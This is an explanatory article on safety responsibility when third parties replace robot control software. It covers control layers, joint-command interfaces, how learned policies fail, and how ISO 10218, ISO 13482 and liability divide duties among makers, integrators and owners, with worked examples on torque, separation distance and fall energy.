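# Who is responsible for safety when third parties replace a robot's control software

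## What is replaced when a robot gets new control software

A robot's control software is the set of programs that turn its goals and sensor readings into motor commands. Most buyers run whatever the maker installed. But many makers sell robots with programming interfaces that let buyers run their own control software, and some owners install new software on robots whose makers never offered that option. In both cases, the company that built the robot no longer writes the code that moves it. If the robot then injures someone, the maker, the programmer, the business that installed the robot and its owner can each argue that someone else was responsible for preventing the injury.

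Replacing a robot's control software used to take a programmer. In December 2025, the Chinese maker Unitree announced an app store for its humanoid robots. According to EHangzhou's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* (2025), users can upload motion models they have trained, and other owners can install them with a single click. CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* (2026) reported that the store opened in May 2026 for the G1, a small humanoid popular with universities, and that the first actions included dancing, boxing and striding. An owner who installs another user's boxing routine may not know which parts of the maker's software are still running. This matters because the protections a robot loses depend on which part of its software is replaced.

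### The layers between a goal and a motor

Engineers usually build robot control in layers, each of which receives goals from the layer above and passes more detailed ones down. The robot company Humanoid describes one such stack in *KinetIQ*. At the top, one program divides work among several robots. A planner on each robot breaks that robot's job into steps such as "lift the tote". The next layer is a learned policy, a trained neural network that maps sensor readings, and sometimes a spoken or written instruction, to robot actions. It produces target poses for parts of the body such as the hands and torso ten times a second. A whole-body controller converts those poses into joint commands 50 times a second while keeping the robot upright, and another layer, running 1,000 times a second, absorbs impacts.

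Other makers divide the work similarly, but at different speeds. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the policy sets joint targets 200 times a second and the balance controller runs 1,000 times a second. The research system *HEX* (2026) also places a learned policy over a separate learned controller that handles balance. The split is a design choice, and *SENTINEL* (2025) avoids it by using one network to turn a language instruction directly into joint targets.

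The motor drives, the electronics that regulate the current in each motor, sit below all of this. They run firmware, which is software stored in the robot's own controllers. Many machines also have safety circuits, such as an emergency-stop button wired to cut motor power or apply brakes. A safety function is any function that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase that risk, such as a monitored speed limit.

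| Layer | Its job | What can go when someone replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Task planner | Chooses the next step | The maker's restrictions on which tasks the robot attempts, and when it gives up |
| Learned policy or motion planner | Turns a step into target poses or speeds | The maker's testing of those motions, and any obstacle avoidance built into them |
| Balance and motion controller | Turns poses or speeds into joint commands | Balance, recovery from stumbles, walking-speed limits |
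| Motor drives and firmware | Turn joint commands into current | Limits on torque, speed and temperature |
| Safety circuits | Stop the machine when something else fails | The last protection that does not depend on the other layers |

The balance controller is lost most abruptly. To command the G1's joints directly, a user first switches off its built-in motion program, which puts the robot in debugging mode. The robot immediately goes limp and falls unless a gantry is holding it, according to the developer guide *Unitree G1* (2026). Unitree's *High-level motion service interface* states that the built-in control exits completely in this mode, so none of the company's walking software keeps running in the background.

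Replacing an upper layer can also disrupt a lower one that hasn't been changed. The G1 lets a user's program move the arms while Unitree's own software does the walking, but the walking controller receives no information about the program's arm movements. If the program holds the arms straight out in front, the robot's weight shifts and the controller steps forward to recover, then steps again because the arms are still out. According to *Unitree G1*, the robot keeps shuffling forward until the program brings the arms back or releases them. Meanwhile, it can walk into whatever is in front of it.

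Some guarantees exist in only one layer of the software. Humanoid puts hard geometric constraints, such as a fixed distance between two hands carrying a box, in its whole-body controller because they are difficult to guarantee in a learned policy. A buyer who keeps the policy but replaces the controller loses those constraints, with no visible change to the policy, which appears to make the decisions. Cutting the power is not always safe either. It suits an arm bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot without power can fall on someone nearby. Some designs therefore keep an independent layer of hardware or software that enforces safety limits regardless of what the replaceable software commands.

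### High-level and low-level interfaces

How much of the control software a buyer can replace depends on which interface the maker provides. A high-level interface accepts goals such as "walk at 0.5 m/s" and leaves balance and limits to the maker's software. A low-level interface accepts commands for each joint (position, speed, torque), so the buyer's software must handle balance and limits. Unitree uses the same two terms for its development kits, and Rainbow Robotics' *Level 1 Developer Guide (High-Level Commands · LV1 SDK)* calls the high-level interface Level 1 and the low-level interface Level 0.

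High-level and low-level interfaces respond differently when the user's program crashes. AgiBot's *7.1 Motion Control Section* describes the high-level interface of the A2 humanoid. In its default walking mode, the robot accepts forward speeds between −0.3 and 1.2 m/s. In the setting meant for navigation, it stops stepping if no new speed command arrives within 500 milliseconds, so a crashed program leaves it standing still. On a G1 in debugging mode, the joints hold the last low-level command they received, and no balance controller is running. Boston Dynamics' *Joint Control API (Beta)*, the low-level interface to the company's robots, addresses the same hazard by requiring an expiry time on every command.

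Low-level access therefore gives developers more work as well as more freedom. Unitree says they write the control algorithms themselves. They must also stop the old software from interfering, because two programs sending commands at once can make the robot jitter. VectorRobotics' *System Interface* describes software that a student team at Carnegie Mellon University wrote for a G1, with separate high-level, low-level, idle and emergency modes. Direct joint control is available only if someone enables it when building the program, and an emergency-stop signal in either active mode puts the robot into a damped state that ends the session. In effect, these are safety functions written by a team that neither made nor sold the robot.

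### What a joint command contains

Low-level interfaces from different makers look remarkably alike. For each joint, the user's program sends five numbers, and the robot computes a torque, or turning force, from them:

τ = Kp (q\* − q) + Kd (v\* − v) + τ_ff

- τ is the torque the motor should produce, in newton-metres (N·m).
- q\* is the target angle and q the measured angle, in radians.
- v\* is the target speed and v the measured speed, in radians per second.
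- Kp is the stiffness: how much torque the motor adds for each radian of position error.
- Kd is the damping: how much torque it adds for each radian per second of speed error.
- τ_ff is the feed-forward torque, a fixed amount the program adds directly, for instance to hold up the weight of the limb.

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper that resists overshooting. Boston Dynamics publishes this formula for its own robots. MagicLab's *Low Level Motion Control Service* (2025) and ZsiBot's *LowLevel SDK API Definition* list the same five values, as does AIFITLAB's *Unitree GO-M8010-6 Motor User Manual* for a single motor. Many learned policies send only target angles and keep the other values fixed. In *SENTINEL*, the policy sends new targets 50 times a second and the joint controller recomputes the torque 200 times a second.

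Suppose a joint is at rest, with a target speed of zero, no feed-forward torque and a stiffness of 100 N·m/rad. If the target angle is 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) away, the torque is 100 × 0.4 = 40 N·m. At the end of a limb 0.3 metres long, that is 40 ÷ 0.3, or about 133 newtons, roughly the weight of a 13.5-kilogram object. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree Go2 User Manual* gives 45 N·m as the peak for the largest joint of the Go2, a robot dog. If somebody's hand is blocking the joint, the error stays at 0.4 radians and the motor keeps pushing with the same 40 N·m until the program changes the target.

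The five numbers don't describe nearby people or falling, so a program that handles either must do so before it chooses the targets. Makers do add limits around the formula. Boston Dynamics caps target positions and torques at what the robot can physically do, but a force well within those caps can still hurt someone. The company also offers an optional speed threshold that puts the robot into a safety state when any joint exceeds it. The user must include the threshold in every command for it to apply.

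Policy authors add their own limits. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026), a study that controls all 29 joints of a G1, multiplies the policy's output for each joint by a quarter of the joint's maximum torque divided by its stiffness. An output of 1 therefore produces a quarter of the maximum torque when the joint is at rest in its default position. This scaling is in the policy author's code, so another policy loaded onto the same robot may not have it.

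### How learned policies are made, and where they fail

Policies for handling objects mostly learn from demonstrations. People steer a robot through a task by remote control while it records camera images and joint movements, and a network learns to reproduce the actions from the images. The most capable of these policies are vision-language-action models, which start from a network already trained on images and text from the web. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) put the training data for one widely used model, π0, at about 10,000 hours of robot operation. They also report a shift towards cheaper sources, including simulation and video of people doing chores.

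Developers more often train walking policies in simulation. In reinforcement learning, a simulated robot tries movements, earns a score for staying up and going where it should, and gradually favours the movements that score well. Figure trained its balance controller in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. Developers vary friction, mass and other physical properties between environments so that the policy also works on the real robot. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) says this method makes policies resilient, but the resulting behaviour is an average solution that isn't tailored to the particular robot and place. The networks are small, with fewer than 10 million parameters, because they have to run in real time.

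Neither method yields a list of the situations the policy can handle. Engineers build a conventional controller around known physics and can often analyse its stability, but *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) argues that large learned models do not offer comparable assurances. The difference is more in predictability than in average quality. Learned walking controllers spread partly because older methods, which plan footholds on a map of the terrain, can fail when that map is noisy, as *REAL* (2026) notes. The same paper observes that vision-based learned policies may malfunction when a sensor does.

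Tests that change one thing at a time show most clearly how quickly performance can collapse. LIBERO is a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and the best policies now score close to 100% on it. In a variant reviewed by Kadam and Parsa, testers moved objects slightly from their training positions, and two models that had scored above 90%, one of them π0, dropped to 0%. In another variant, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), changing the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%. Newer designs hold up better against some changes. A model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost less than two percentage points to altered lighting, background or sensor noise, but 21.3 points when objects were rearranged.

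In trials on physical robots, the size of the loss also varies by task. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained to tolerate new camera positions closed a laptop lid in 30 of 30 attempts from a camera position it had never seen. The same method succeeded in only 14 of 30 attempts at placing headphones on a stand. A buyer who had tested only the laptop task would have had no warning of the headphone failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains more generally that even minor, seemingly indistinguishable changes in the surroundings can take a policy outside the conditions its training covered well.

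A policy's developer cannot vouch for it in a place the developer has never seen. Whoever installs the robot knows the room, the camera mounting and the people who walk past, but usually did not train the policy and cannot find hidden weaknesses by inspecting its weights. More training reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) concedes that no training pipeline will cover every situation a robot may meet.

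### The parties

Seven parties recur in these cases.

- The hardware maker designs and builds the robot. The law usually speaks of the manufacturer: whoever makes the machine and markets it under their name, or whom the law treats as having done so.
- The distributor imports or resells it. MYBOTSHOP, for example, sells and supports the Go2 in Germany.
- The policy author writes or trains the replacement software. Hugging Face's *Unitree G1* explains how to run walking policies from NVIDIA and Amazon on Unitree's humanoid, so the author may be a large company with no part in selling the robot, or equally a student with an app-store account.
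- The integrator combines a robot with tools, software and safeguards into a working application.
- The employer puts people to work beside it.
- The owner decides what runs on it and where.
- The bystander had no say in any of this and may be the one who gets hurt.

In a factory, these roles often belong to separate firms with contracts between them. At home, one hobbyist can be the owner, integrator and policy author, and there is no employer. Unitree is now both a robot maker and the operator of an app store that distributes third parties' motions to its customers' robots.

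### Three kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean three different things, and the answers need not match.

Regulatory duties apply before anyone gets hurt, and a regulator can enforce them even if no one ever is. Laws or technical standards may require a risk assessment, which is a documented process of finding hazards, judging their severity and likelihood, and choosing protective measures. They may also require a conformity assessment, which shows that a product meets legal safety requirements before it is sold or used. These duties normally fall first on the manufacturer, but some laws pass them to someone who changes the machine substantially enough.

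Liability is decided after someone is harmed, when a court asks whether the injured person can recover money and from whom. The court may look for carelessness, or for a defect under product liability, which is the duty to compensate people harmed by a defective product. A company may be liable even if it met every regulatory duty, and breaching a duty does not automatically make it pay for an injury the breach did not cause.

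A contract sets out what the parties have promised each other. MYBOTSHOP provides its information and services for the Go2 "AS IS" and disclaims liability for damages arising from use of its materials, "whether in contract, tort, or otherwise" (tort law covers wrongs outside contract, such as negligence). Whether a court would uphold such a clause against a customer depends on the country and the facts. A passer-by knocked over by the robot never agreed to the clause. A contract can also shift the cost of claims, for instance where an integrator has promised to reimburse the maker.

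In all three cases, it also matters whether the maker invited the replacement or tried to prevent it. Unitree publishes simulators and training code that help users build policies and run them on its robots. Boston Dynamics restricts joint-level access to customers with a special licence, but describes the interface as a way to run trained policies. AgiBot keeps the A2's leg joints closed by default, but points developers who want to replace its walking algorithms to a separate guide. These companies have chosen to let other people's software move their machines, so they could hardly claim that they didn't expect it.

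The maker's position is different when an owner unlocks or jailbreaks a device, meaning the owner removes a technical restriction on what software it runs or what commands it accepts. The maker then had no chance to set conditions and may not know that it happened. Even so, a maker may have to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use it did not intend but should expect from ordinary human behaviour, so locking the interface does not by itself settle whether the maker is responsible. A company can also invite changes at one layer and warn against them at another. Unitree invites customers to send its motors any joint command, but the manual for one of those motors calls loading firmware of unknown origin "extremely dangerous" and lists personal injury and a void warranty among the risks.

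## Industrial arms: how ISO 10218 divides duties between manufacturer and integrator

Factories had to divide responsibility for safety long before robots ran learned policies. An industrial arm comes without a gripper, a task or a fence, and someone other than its maker has nearly always written the program that moves it. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, therefore has one part for the manufacturer and another for the integrator, who turns the arm into a working installation. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025), the 2025 edition took nearly eight years and was the first major revision since 2011.

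### The arm and the application

Part 1 covers the arm by itself. *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the UK edition from the British standards body BSI, describes the robot in Part 1's scope as "an incomplete machine". The manufacturer must design it safely, build in safety functions, measure its stopping time and distance, and give all this information to the installers. The manufacturer cannot assess the finished installation because it doesn't know what the arm will hold or who will stand next to it.

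Part 2 covers the robot application and the robot cell. An application is the arm with its tool, workpieces, supporting equipment and task program. A cell is an application plus the safeguards that protect people from it. The foreword to BSI's edition of Part 2 (2025) lists the emphasis on the application, including its task program, among the main changes since 2011. A firm that loads a new program has therefore changed the application, which Part 2 requires someone to assess, even if the firm never touches the hardware.

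Whoever does the integration work is the integrator, whatever the company calls itself. Roberta Nelson Shea leads the ISO working group behind the standard and also works for the arm maker Universal Robots. In *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), she points out that many factories buy equipment and assemble it themselves in the belief that Part 2 does not apply to them. It does, because its requirements apply to the integration, whichever kind of company does it. A robot cell doesn't need a fence, because laser scanners, light curtains or the arm's own safety functions can protect people instead.

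Both parts of ISO 10218 cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, but Part 1 is limited to what the manufacturer can foresee and Part 2 to what the integrator can foresee. A manufacturer that sells a joint-torque interface can expect customers to send it bad torque commands. It can hardly expect one customer's control policy to swing a soldering iron at head height, but the integrator who mounted the soldering iron can.

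The integrator must also give the user a handbook that describes the cell's intended use, its range of motion and how to set it up. A firm that wants to change the program can start by comparing the new behaviour with that description. If the handbook describes an arm that moves boxes between two fixed points and the new policy makes it sort any objects on a table, the old risk assessment covered a different application.

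### What the 2025 edition made explicit

According to Nelson Shea, the revision mostly makes explicit what careful readers had already inferred. The 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, and the new edition requires more than 20. They include monitored speed limits, limits on stopping time and distance, and a monitored standstill, which keeps the motors powered but stops the arm if it moves. According to ANSI, the US standards institute, Part 1 grew from 50 pages to 95 and Part 2 from 72 to 223.

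Part 1 now also divides robots into Class I and Class II, which determines how reliable their safety functions must be, and includes a test for the maximum force a Class I arm can exert. Both parts add cybersecurity requirements where security affects safety. These matter for replaceable software because a network port that accepts joint commands from a researcher's computer could also accept them from an intruder's.

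The new edition also incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" throughout, on the grounds that only an application can be shown to be safe for collaboration. For example, even a gently moving arm with a foam gripper can cut someone if it holds a knife.

Part 2 sets out two main ways to let people work near a moving arm. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track people and the arm slows or stops before anyone can reach it. In power and force limiting, the arm may touch people, but the force must stay below the level that causes injury. The limits depend on the part of the body and on whether the arm traps it or only bumps it. ISO/TS 15066 allowed 140 newtons on a trapped hand, about twice that for a brief impact, and only 65 newtons on a trapped face. The 40 N·m joint in the previous section's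 example pushed with 133 newtons, just under the limit for a trapped hand and about twice the limit for a trapped face.

In Part 2, the annex on separation distance is normative, so an integrator must follow it to claim compliance. The annex with the contact limits is informative, meaning guidance, although a separate clause covers checking biomechanical limits in the finished cell.

### How reliable a safety function must be

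A speed limit protects people only if the circuit that enforces it works. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades such circuits in five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a range for the chance of a dangerous failure in an hour of operation. The chance is between one in ten million and one in a million at level d, and can be as high as one in 100,000 at level b. The standard also defines categories of circuit structure. In Category 3, a single fault must not disable the safety function, so designers usually provide two channels that check each other.

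Franka Robotics applies these grades to the Franka Research 3, a seven-jointed arm common in robotics laboratories. Its *Product Manual Franka Research 3* (2025) rates the emergency-stop input, the speed and position limits, the monitored standstill and all three ways of stopping the arm at level d, Category 3. The function that cuts power to the gripper has only level b. The company warns customers not to rely on any function without a safety rating.

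Collision detection is one of the unrated functions. The arm has torque sensors in every joint and can detect a light touch, but Franka Robotics' *Operating Manual Franka Research 3* (2025) states that its reaction to a collision depends on the user's programming and "is not a safety feature". In Franka Robotics' sample program, the user's code sets the collision thresholds. A policy developer who raises them to stop nuisance interruptions weakens a protection that people nearby may be relying on.

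A performance level is hard to justify for a learned policy. Engineers normally base the level on component failure rates, circuit structure, self-diagnosis and strict rules for writing software, and none of these carries over easily to a trained network. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a policy fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a developer would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure. That is roughly 340 years of continuous operation for one arm, or three and a half years for 100 arms, and the developer would have to start again after retraining the policy. Integrators therefore have good reason to put the safety functions outside the policy and to assume that the policy may send any command.

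### A certified arm with a new policy

Suppose a firm has a certified arm that moves parts from a tray to a machine. The integrator assessed the cell for one fixed path, one gripper and one kind of part. The firm now trains a policy to pick parts from a jumbled bin and connects it to the arm through an interface meant for research, without changing the arm or moving the cell's fence.

By replacing the task program, the firm has become the integrator of a changed application, so it must redo the risk assessment or hire someone to do it. The arm's maker has no such duty under Part 2, because the arm is still the same product it sold. If another company trained the policy, that company can supply test results and known failures, but the firm remains responsible for the assessment. Franka Robotics states in its *Product Manual* that the integrator is obliged to carry out a risk analysis and that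 the company cannot offer one set of safeguards for every use.

With a fixed program, the integrator can watch the entire motion and take measurements at its most hazardous point. A learned policy can move the robot anywhere and at any speed the safety functions allow, and it may make a particular motion for the first time months after installation. The object it picks up matters as much as the path it takes. BSI's edition of Part 2 contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues, and a policy trained to pick up any object in view could handle both in the same minute.

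How often the firm must repeat the assessment depends on what the assessment assumes. If it relies only on the limits that the safety functions enforce, it remains valid when the firm retrains the policy for the same parts, tool and workspace. But if it also relies on the policy's behaviour, such as always keeping a blade below waist height, the firm must reassess that assumption every time the weights change.

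### Which safety functions stay active

The answer varies by manufacturer, and a firm that changes arms cannot assume that a familiar safeguard comes with the new one.

Universal Robots offers joint-torque control on all its collaborative arms. The user's program must send a new torque for each joint 500 times a second, or the arm returns to position control. According to the command's reference page, *direct_torque*, torque control bypasses many of the features that make the arm yield on contact, but the configured safety limits remain active and the arm stops if it violates them. ROS's *reverse interface*, which documents the open-source driver, warns that large torques in free space can accelerate the arm enough to trigger this stop. Companies already use the interface to run learned behaviour on real arms. According to Universal Robots, NVIDIA used an early version to transfer gear-assembly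 skills from simulation.

The manufacturer KUKA takes a similar approach in its iiQKA control system. ROS's *Environment setup for KUKA.iiQKA.ExternalAPI.Control* states that the enabled safety limits also apply to externally commanded movements, and that any violation ends the external session. In test mode, a person must also hold down an enabling button while the arm moves. KUKA's lightweight LBR iiwa arm has a different interface, which Quanser's *KUKA LBR FRI Timebase* describes as accepting joint positions or torques, typically 1,000 times a second. The iiQKA rules do not necessarily apply to the iiwa, so an integrator has to check that arm's safety configuration separately.

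Franka Robotics' Franka Control Interface also accepts commands 1,000 times a second, including torques, but the *Operating Manual* warns that the interface cannot control the arm while safety-rated limits on tool speed or position are active. A firm that relied on a monitored speed limit under the old program must disable it before the new policy can run. The arm keeps its emergency stop and safety inputs, but loses the limit that would have restrained it if the policy commanded excessive speed.

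The integrator can still use the monitored standstill. If a laser scanner connected to a safety input detects someone, the arm stops and the interface reports an error. After the person leaves, the arm stays still until the user's program issues a new command. This protects people as long as the scanner detects them early enough, and the distance required depends on how fast the arm may be moving.

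Franka Robotics also divides access to the settings by role. An administrator can install software and program the arm, but only a user with the safety operator role can edit the safety configuration, so a policy developer with an administrator account cannot loosen the limits. The administrator can still set the gripper's mass and inertia values. Franka Robotics classes these as non-safety settings, although it warns that wrong values can cause unexpected movement that injures someone.

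### How far away people must be

In speed and separation monitoring, the arm must stop before a person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066 gave the required distance as the sum of everything that can close the gap in the meantime:

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S is the protective separation distance, in metres.
- v_h is the person's speed towards the robot. Integrators assume 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, if they do not measure it.
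- T_r is the reaction time: how long the sensors and controller take to detect the person and order a stop, in seconds.
- T_s is the stopping time: how long the arm takes to stop after that order.
- v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- B is the stopping distance: how far the arm travels while braking.
- C allows for a hand or arm reaching past the sensor before it detects the person.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

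The person keeps walking during both the reaction time and the stopping time. The arm moves at full speed during the reaction time, then slows to a halt over the distance B. This table shows two illustrative cases, and the three margins add up to 0.2 m in each.

| What closes the gap | Arm at 1.0 m/s, stopping in 0.3 s | Arm at 2.0 m/s, stopping in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.96 m |
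| Arm before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 2.0 × 0.1 = 0.20 m |
| Arm while braking | 0.15 m | 0.50 m |
| Margins | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Separation distance** | **1.09 m** | **1.86 m** |

Doubling the arm's speed adds 0.77 m, of which 0.32 m is the extra distance the person walks while the faster arm stops.

Suppose the firm set its scanner to 1.09 m for the old program, and the new policy moves the arm at 2.0 m/s towards someone who walks in. By the time the scanner and controller react, the gap has shrunk by 0.36 m. The arm then brakes steadily but reaches the person about a quarter of a second later, still moving at roughly 1.1 m/s. Every component has worked as designed, but the scanner's setting was calculated for a slower program.

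A safety-rated speed limit of 1.0 m/s prevents this by making the calculation independent of the policy. The formula uses the arm's speed, stopping time and stopping distance. If a separate monitor stops the arm whenever it exceeds 1.0 m/s, a distance of 1.09 m is enough whether the arm runs a hand-written program, a learned policy or a policy with a serious fault. Cars running openpilot, discussed later, similarly separate a learned model from the software that filters its commands.

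The argument depends on some physical assumptions that a policy can still violate. Stopping time varies with the load and how far the arm is extended, so the integrator should measure it in the worst position with the heaviest part. A torque command can also push the arm slightly past the limit before the monitor reacts, so the calculation should use a somewhat higher speed.

Long objects are a less obvious problem because their ends can exceed the speed limit undetected. Franka's speed limit, where it can be used, monitors the elbow, the wrist, the mounting flange and any tool points the customer defines. If the flange swings at 1.0 m/s at a radius of 0.8 m and the arm is holding a rod that extends 0.4 m beyond it, the rod's tip moves at 1.5 m/s, but no monitored point has exceeded the limit. The integrator would need to define a point at the end of the longest object the arm can pick up,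 or prevent the arm from picking up long objects.

An integrator cannot rely on the speed-limit argument for a Franka arm run through its research interface. The integrator must base the safety distance on the fastest motion the arm is physically capable of and place the scanner or barrier accordingly. In the illustrative figures, this takes up another 0.77 m of floor on each side where people can approach, and that lost space is the main drawback of running an unrestricted policy.

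Separation distance also accounts only for the moving arm and what it firmly holds. A policy can make the gripper drop a part, or throw one by releasing it in mid-swing, even within the speed limit. The *Product Manual* warns that objects may fall from the gripper when its power goes off, and recommends safety shoes. The repeat assessment must cover dropped and thrown parts as well as the distance to the arm.

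### The US version and the employer

The United States has adopted both parts of ISO 10218 as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, published by the industry group Association for Advancing Automation (A3). The Robot Report says Parts 1 and 2 were approved in August 2025 and the full document was released in October. The US version adds a third part for companies that use robot cells. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), A3 wrote it because the international standard left a gap in what users must do to keep a cell safe after installation. This gap matters more when a robot runs a learned policy, because the user may retrain the policy many times after the original integrator has left.

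Employers have a separate legal duty under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 to keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has long enforced robot safety without a robot-specific regulation, relying on this general duty and on broader rules for guarding machines and isolating their power during maintenance. OSHA can use an industry standard such as R15.06 as evidence that a hazard is recognised, so an employer that loads a new control policy without reassessing the cell would struggle to argue that the hazard was unrecognised.

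Whoever operates a robot remains responsible for safety after hiring an integrator or buying the control policy from a specialist. Robot makers remind customers of this in their manuals. Franka made the operator of its earlier Panda arm responsible for complying with OSHA rules and for training and supervising staff. In the manual for its newer arm, the "responsible person" may be the employer, the director of a research institute or a delegate. In a university laboratory, that could be a professor who has not read the policy's code.

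### Where the standard stops

ISO 10218 is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. A factory can require compliance in its purchase order, which makes it a contractual obligation for the integrator. In its edition, BSI describes the standard as "one voluntary means of conforming" to the European Union's legal requirements for machinery. BSI also notes in both parts that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations". The section on the Machinery Regulation covers how the EU requirements affect software changes.

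For now, firms also have to check which edition applies. European standards bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards, and Nelson Shea expects every manufacturer to have gaps to close before then. The Franka *Operating Manual* of October 2025 still cites the 2011 edition of Part 1. If an integrator combines a new control policy with an older arm, the arm may lack safety functions that the new Part 1 requires.

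A manufacturer's intended use can be narrower than the uses the standard covers. Franka Robotics sells the Research 3 exclusively for research and development, in universities or in industry, and classes any other use as misuse that voids its warranty and liability. A firm that develops a bin-picking policy on the arm in its laboratory is within those terms. If it then moves the same arm and policy to a production line, where the risk to workers is greater, it can no longer rely on the manufacturer's warranty or liability.

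The standard also assumes a workplace. Both parts exclude consumer products and service robots that the public can reach. ISO's page for Part 2, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), also lists exclusions for hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access. An arm that makes coffee within customers' reach can therefore fall outside the standard, even if an identical arm doing the same job in a staff canteen fully complies. The standard also doesn't cover someone who buys a used industrial arm and runs a downloaded policy on it at home. The closest equivalent for household and service robots is ISO 13482.

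## Household and service robots: ISO 13482 and the missing integrator

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for robots that work in homes, shops and other places where most people have no robot training. The 2014 edition covers "personal care robots" and names three types: mobile servant robots, which fetch and carry things; physical assistant robots, such as powered leg supports; and person carriers, which people ride.

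ISO 13482 has been under revision since November 2021, according to *Robotics*, a catalogue entry from the German standards institute DIN. The public draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers service robots in general, whether stationary, mobile or wearable, in households and businesses. It drops person carriers and adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts. ISO registered a final draft in July 2025 but still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026, so the 2014 edition remained current.

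The 2024 draft excludes toys, medical devices, flying robots, anything that travels faster than 20 km/h, and industrial robots covered by ISO 10218. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers have their own standards. If a robot has several intended uses, the draft applies as long as one of them is within its scope. It therefore applies to a humanoid that its maker advertises for both factories and homes.

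### What the maker has to anticipate

For most hazards, the draft sets out the same sequence for the maker: design the hazard out where possible, add safeguards, warn the user about any remaining risk, and check that the measures work. The hazards include batteries, collisions, navigation errors, wrong autonomous decisions and tipping over with a load. Other clauses cover safety functions, such as speed, force and stability control, and how reliable each must be.

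According to the draft's introduction, "the manufacturer and the supplier" must meet these requirements. The draft includes some guidance on installation and use, but unlike ISO 10218 it has no separate part for an integrator. A household buyer unpacks the robot and switches it on, so the manufacturer has to make the decisions in advance that an integrator would have made on site.

The draft defines an "allowed contact" as any contact with the robot that the manufacturer permits, so the manufacturer decides, without meeting the customers, whether the robot may touch them. According to a footnote on the references for approach speeds and body dimensions, makers should also check whether those data suit the robot's users, especially elderly people and children. For example, the 1.6 m/s walking speed assumed in factories does not fit a toddler or someone with a walking frame.

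Suppose a company sells a robot that carries laundry around the house. Its engineers cap the robot's walking speed, train its control policy to avoid stairs, limit its grip force, and warn in the manual against leaving it alone with small children. Then they test all of this together. Their safety assessment relies on assumptions about homes in general and applies only to the software they tested.

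### When the owner installs a different policy

The owner now downloads a policy that also clears the table. If the speed cap is in software below the interface, it still applies. The refusal to climb stairs was part of the old policy, so it is gone. The grip limit may have been set for towels, and the robot is now picking up knives and hot pans. The warning in the manual is still sensible, but it is based on an assessment that didn't cover knives or hot pans.

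A firm that replaced a robot's control software in a factory would become the integrator and have to repeat the risk assessment. ISO 13482 gives the householder no such role. It doesn't clearly cover the policy's developer either, because the draft refers to the supplier *of the service robot*, and someone who uploads a motion file has not supplied a robot. Under that wording, a company that resells the robot with its own policy installed would count as a supplier, while a hobbyist who shares the same policy online probably would not. Consumer safety law may still apply to some of these people, but the standard doesn't make anyone responsible for repeating the risk assessment.

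One response is that the maker should have covered the change from the start. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, notes that the 2014 edition already requires makers to minimise instability caused by failure or reasonably foreseeable misuse. Replacement policies are foreseeable wherever the maker invites them. A warning in the manual helps, but the draft places warnings after design and safeguards.

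Nobody can assess a policy that doesn't exist yet, but the maker can limit how the robot responds to any command, as a careful integrator does with an arm. This is practical for a wheeled robot with a light arm. Low caps on speed and force, enforced below the replaceable software, keep the worst case tolerable for many household tasks, although no force cap makes it safe for the robot to handle a knife. If a monitor detects a violation, it can cut the power and the robot rolls to a halt. A robot that balances on two legs has no equally simple way to stop.

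### Why an emergency stop can make things worse

Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid may be unsafe even with every joint braked and powered off, because engineers must assume that any locked pose is unstable. The robot stays upright only while its controller keeps making corrections, and an emergency stop that cuts the power ends them.

The energy of the resulting fall is easy to estimate:

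E = m g h

- E is the energy released, in joules (J).
- m is the robot's mass, in kilograms.
- g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s².
- h is how far the robot's centre of mass drops, in metres.

A 35 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.6 m releases 35 × 9.81 × 0.6 ≈ 206 J, as much as a 21 kg suitcase dropped from one metre. Prather and Keller put the average humanoid now in development at 66 kg and 163 cm. If its centre of mass also starts at half its height and ends near the floor, the energy is about 528 J. A person underneath would absorb only part of this energy and the floor would absorb the rest, but a metal head or shoulder could hit the person.

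The speed at which the robot's head hits the floor also depends on how it falls. If the 35 kg robot is 1.2 m tall and topples stiffly from its feet like a uniform pole, the top of its head lands at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.2), or about 5.9 m/s. The fall takes roughly a second from a five-degree lean. If its joints go limp, the robot crumples and its head probably lands more slowly and closer to its feet, but there are still 206 J to absorb.

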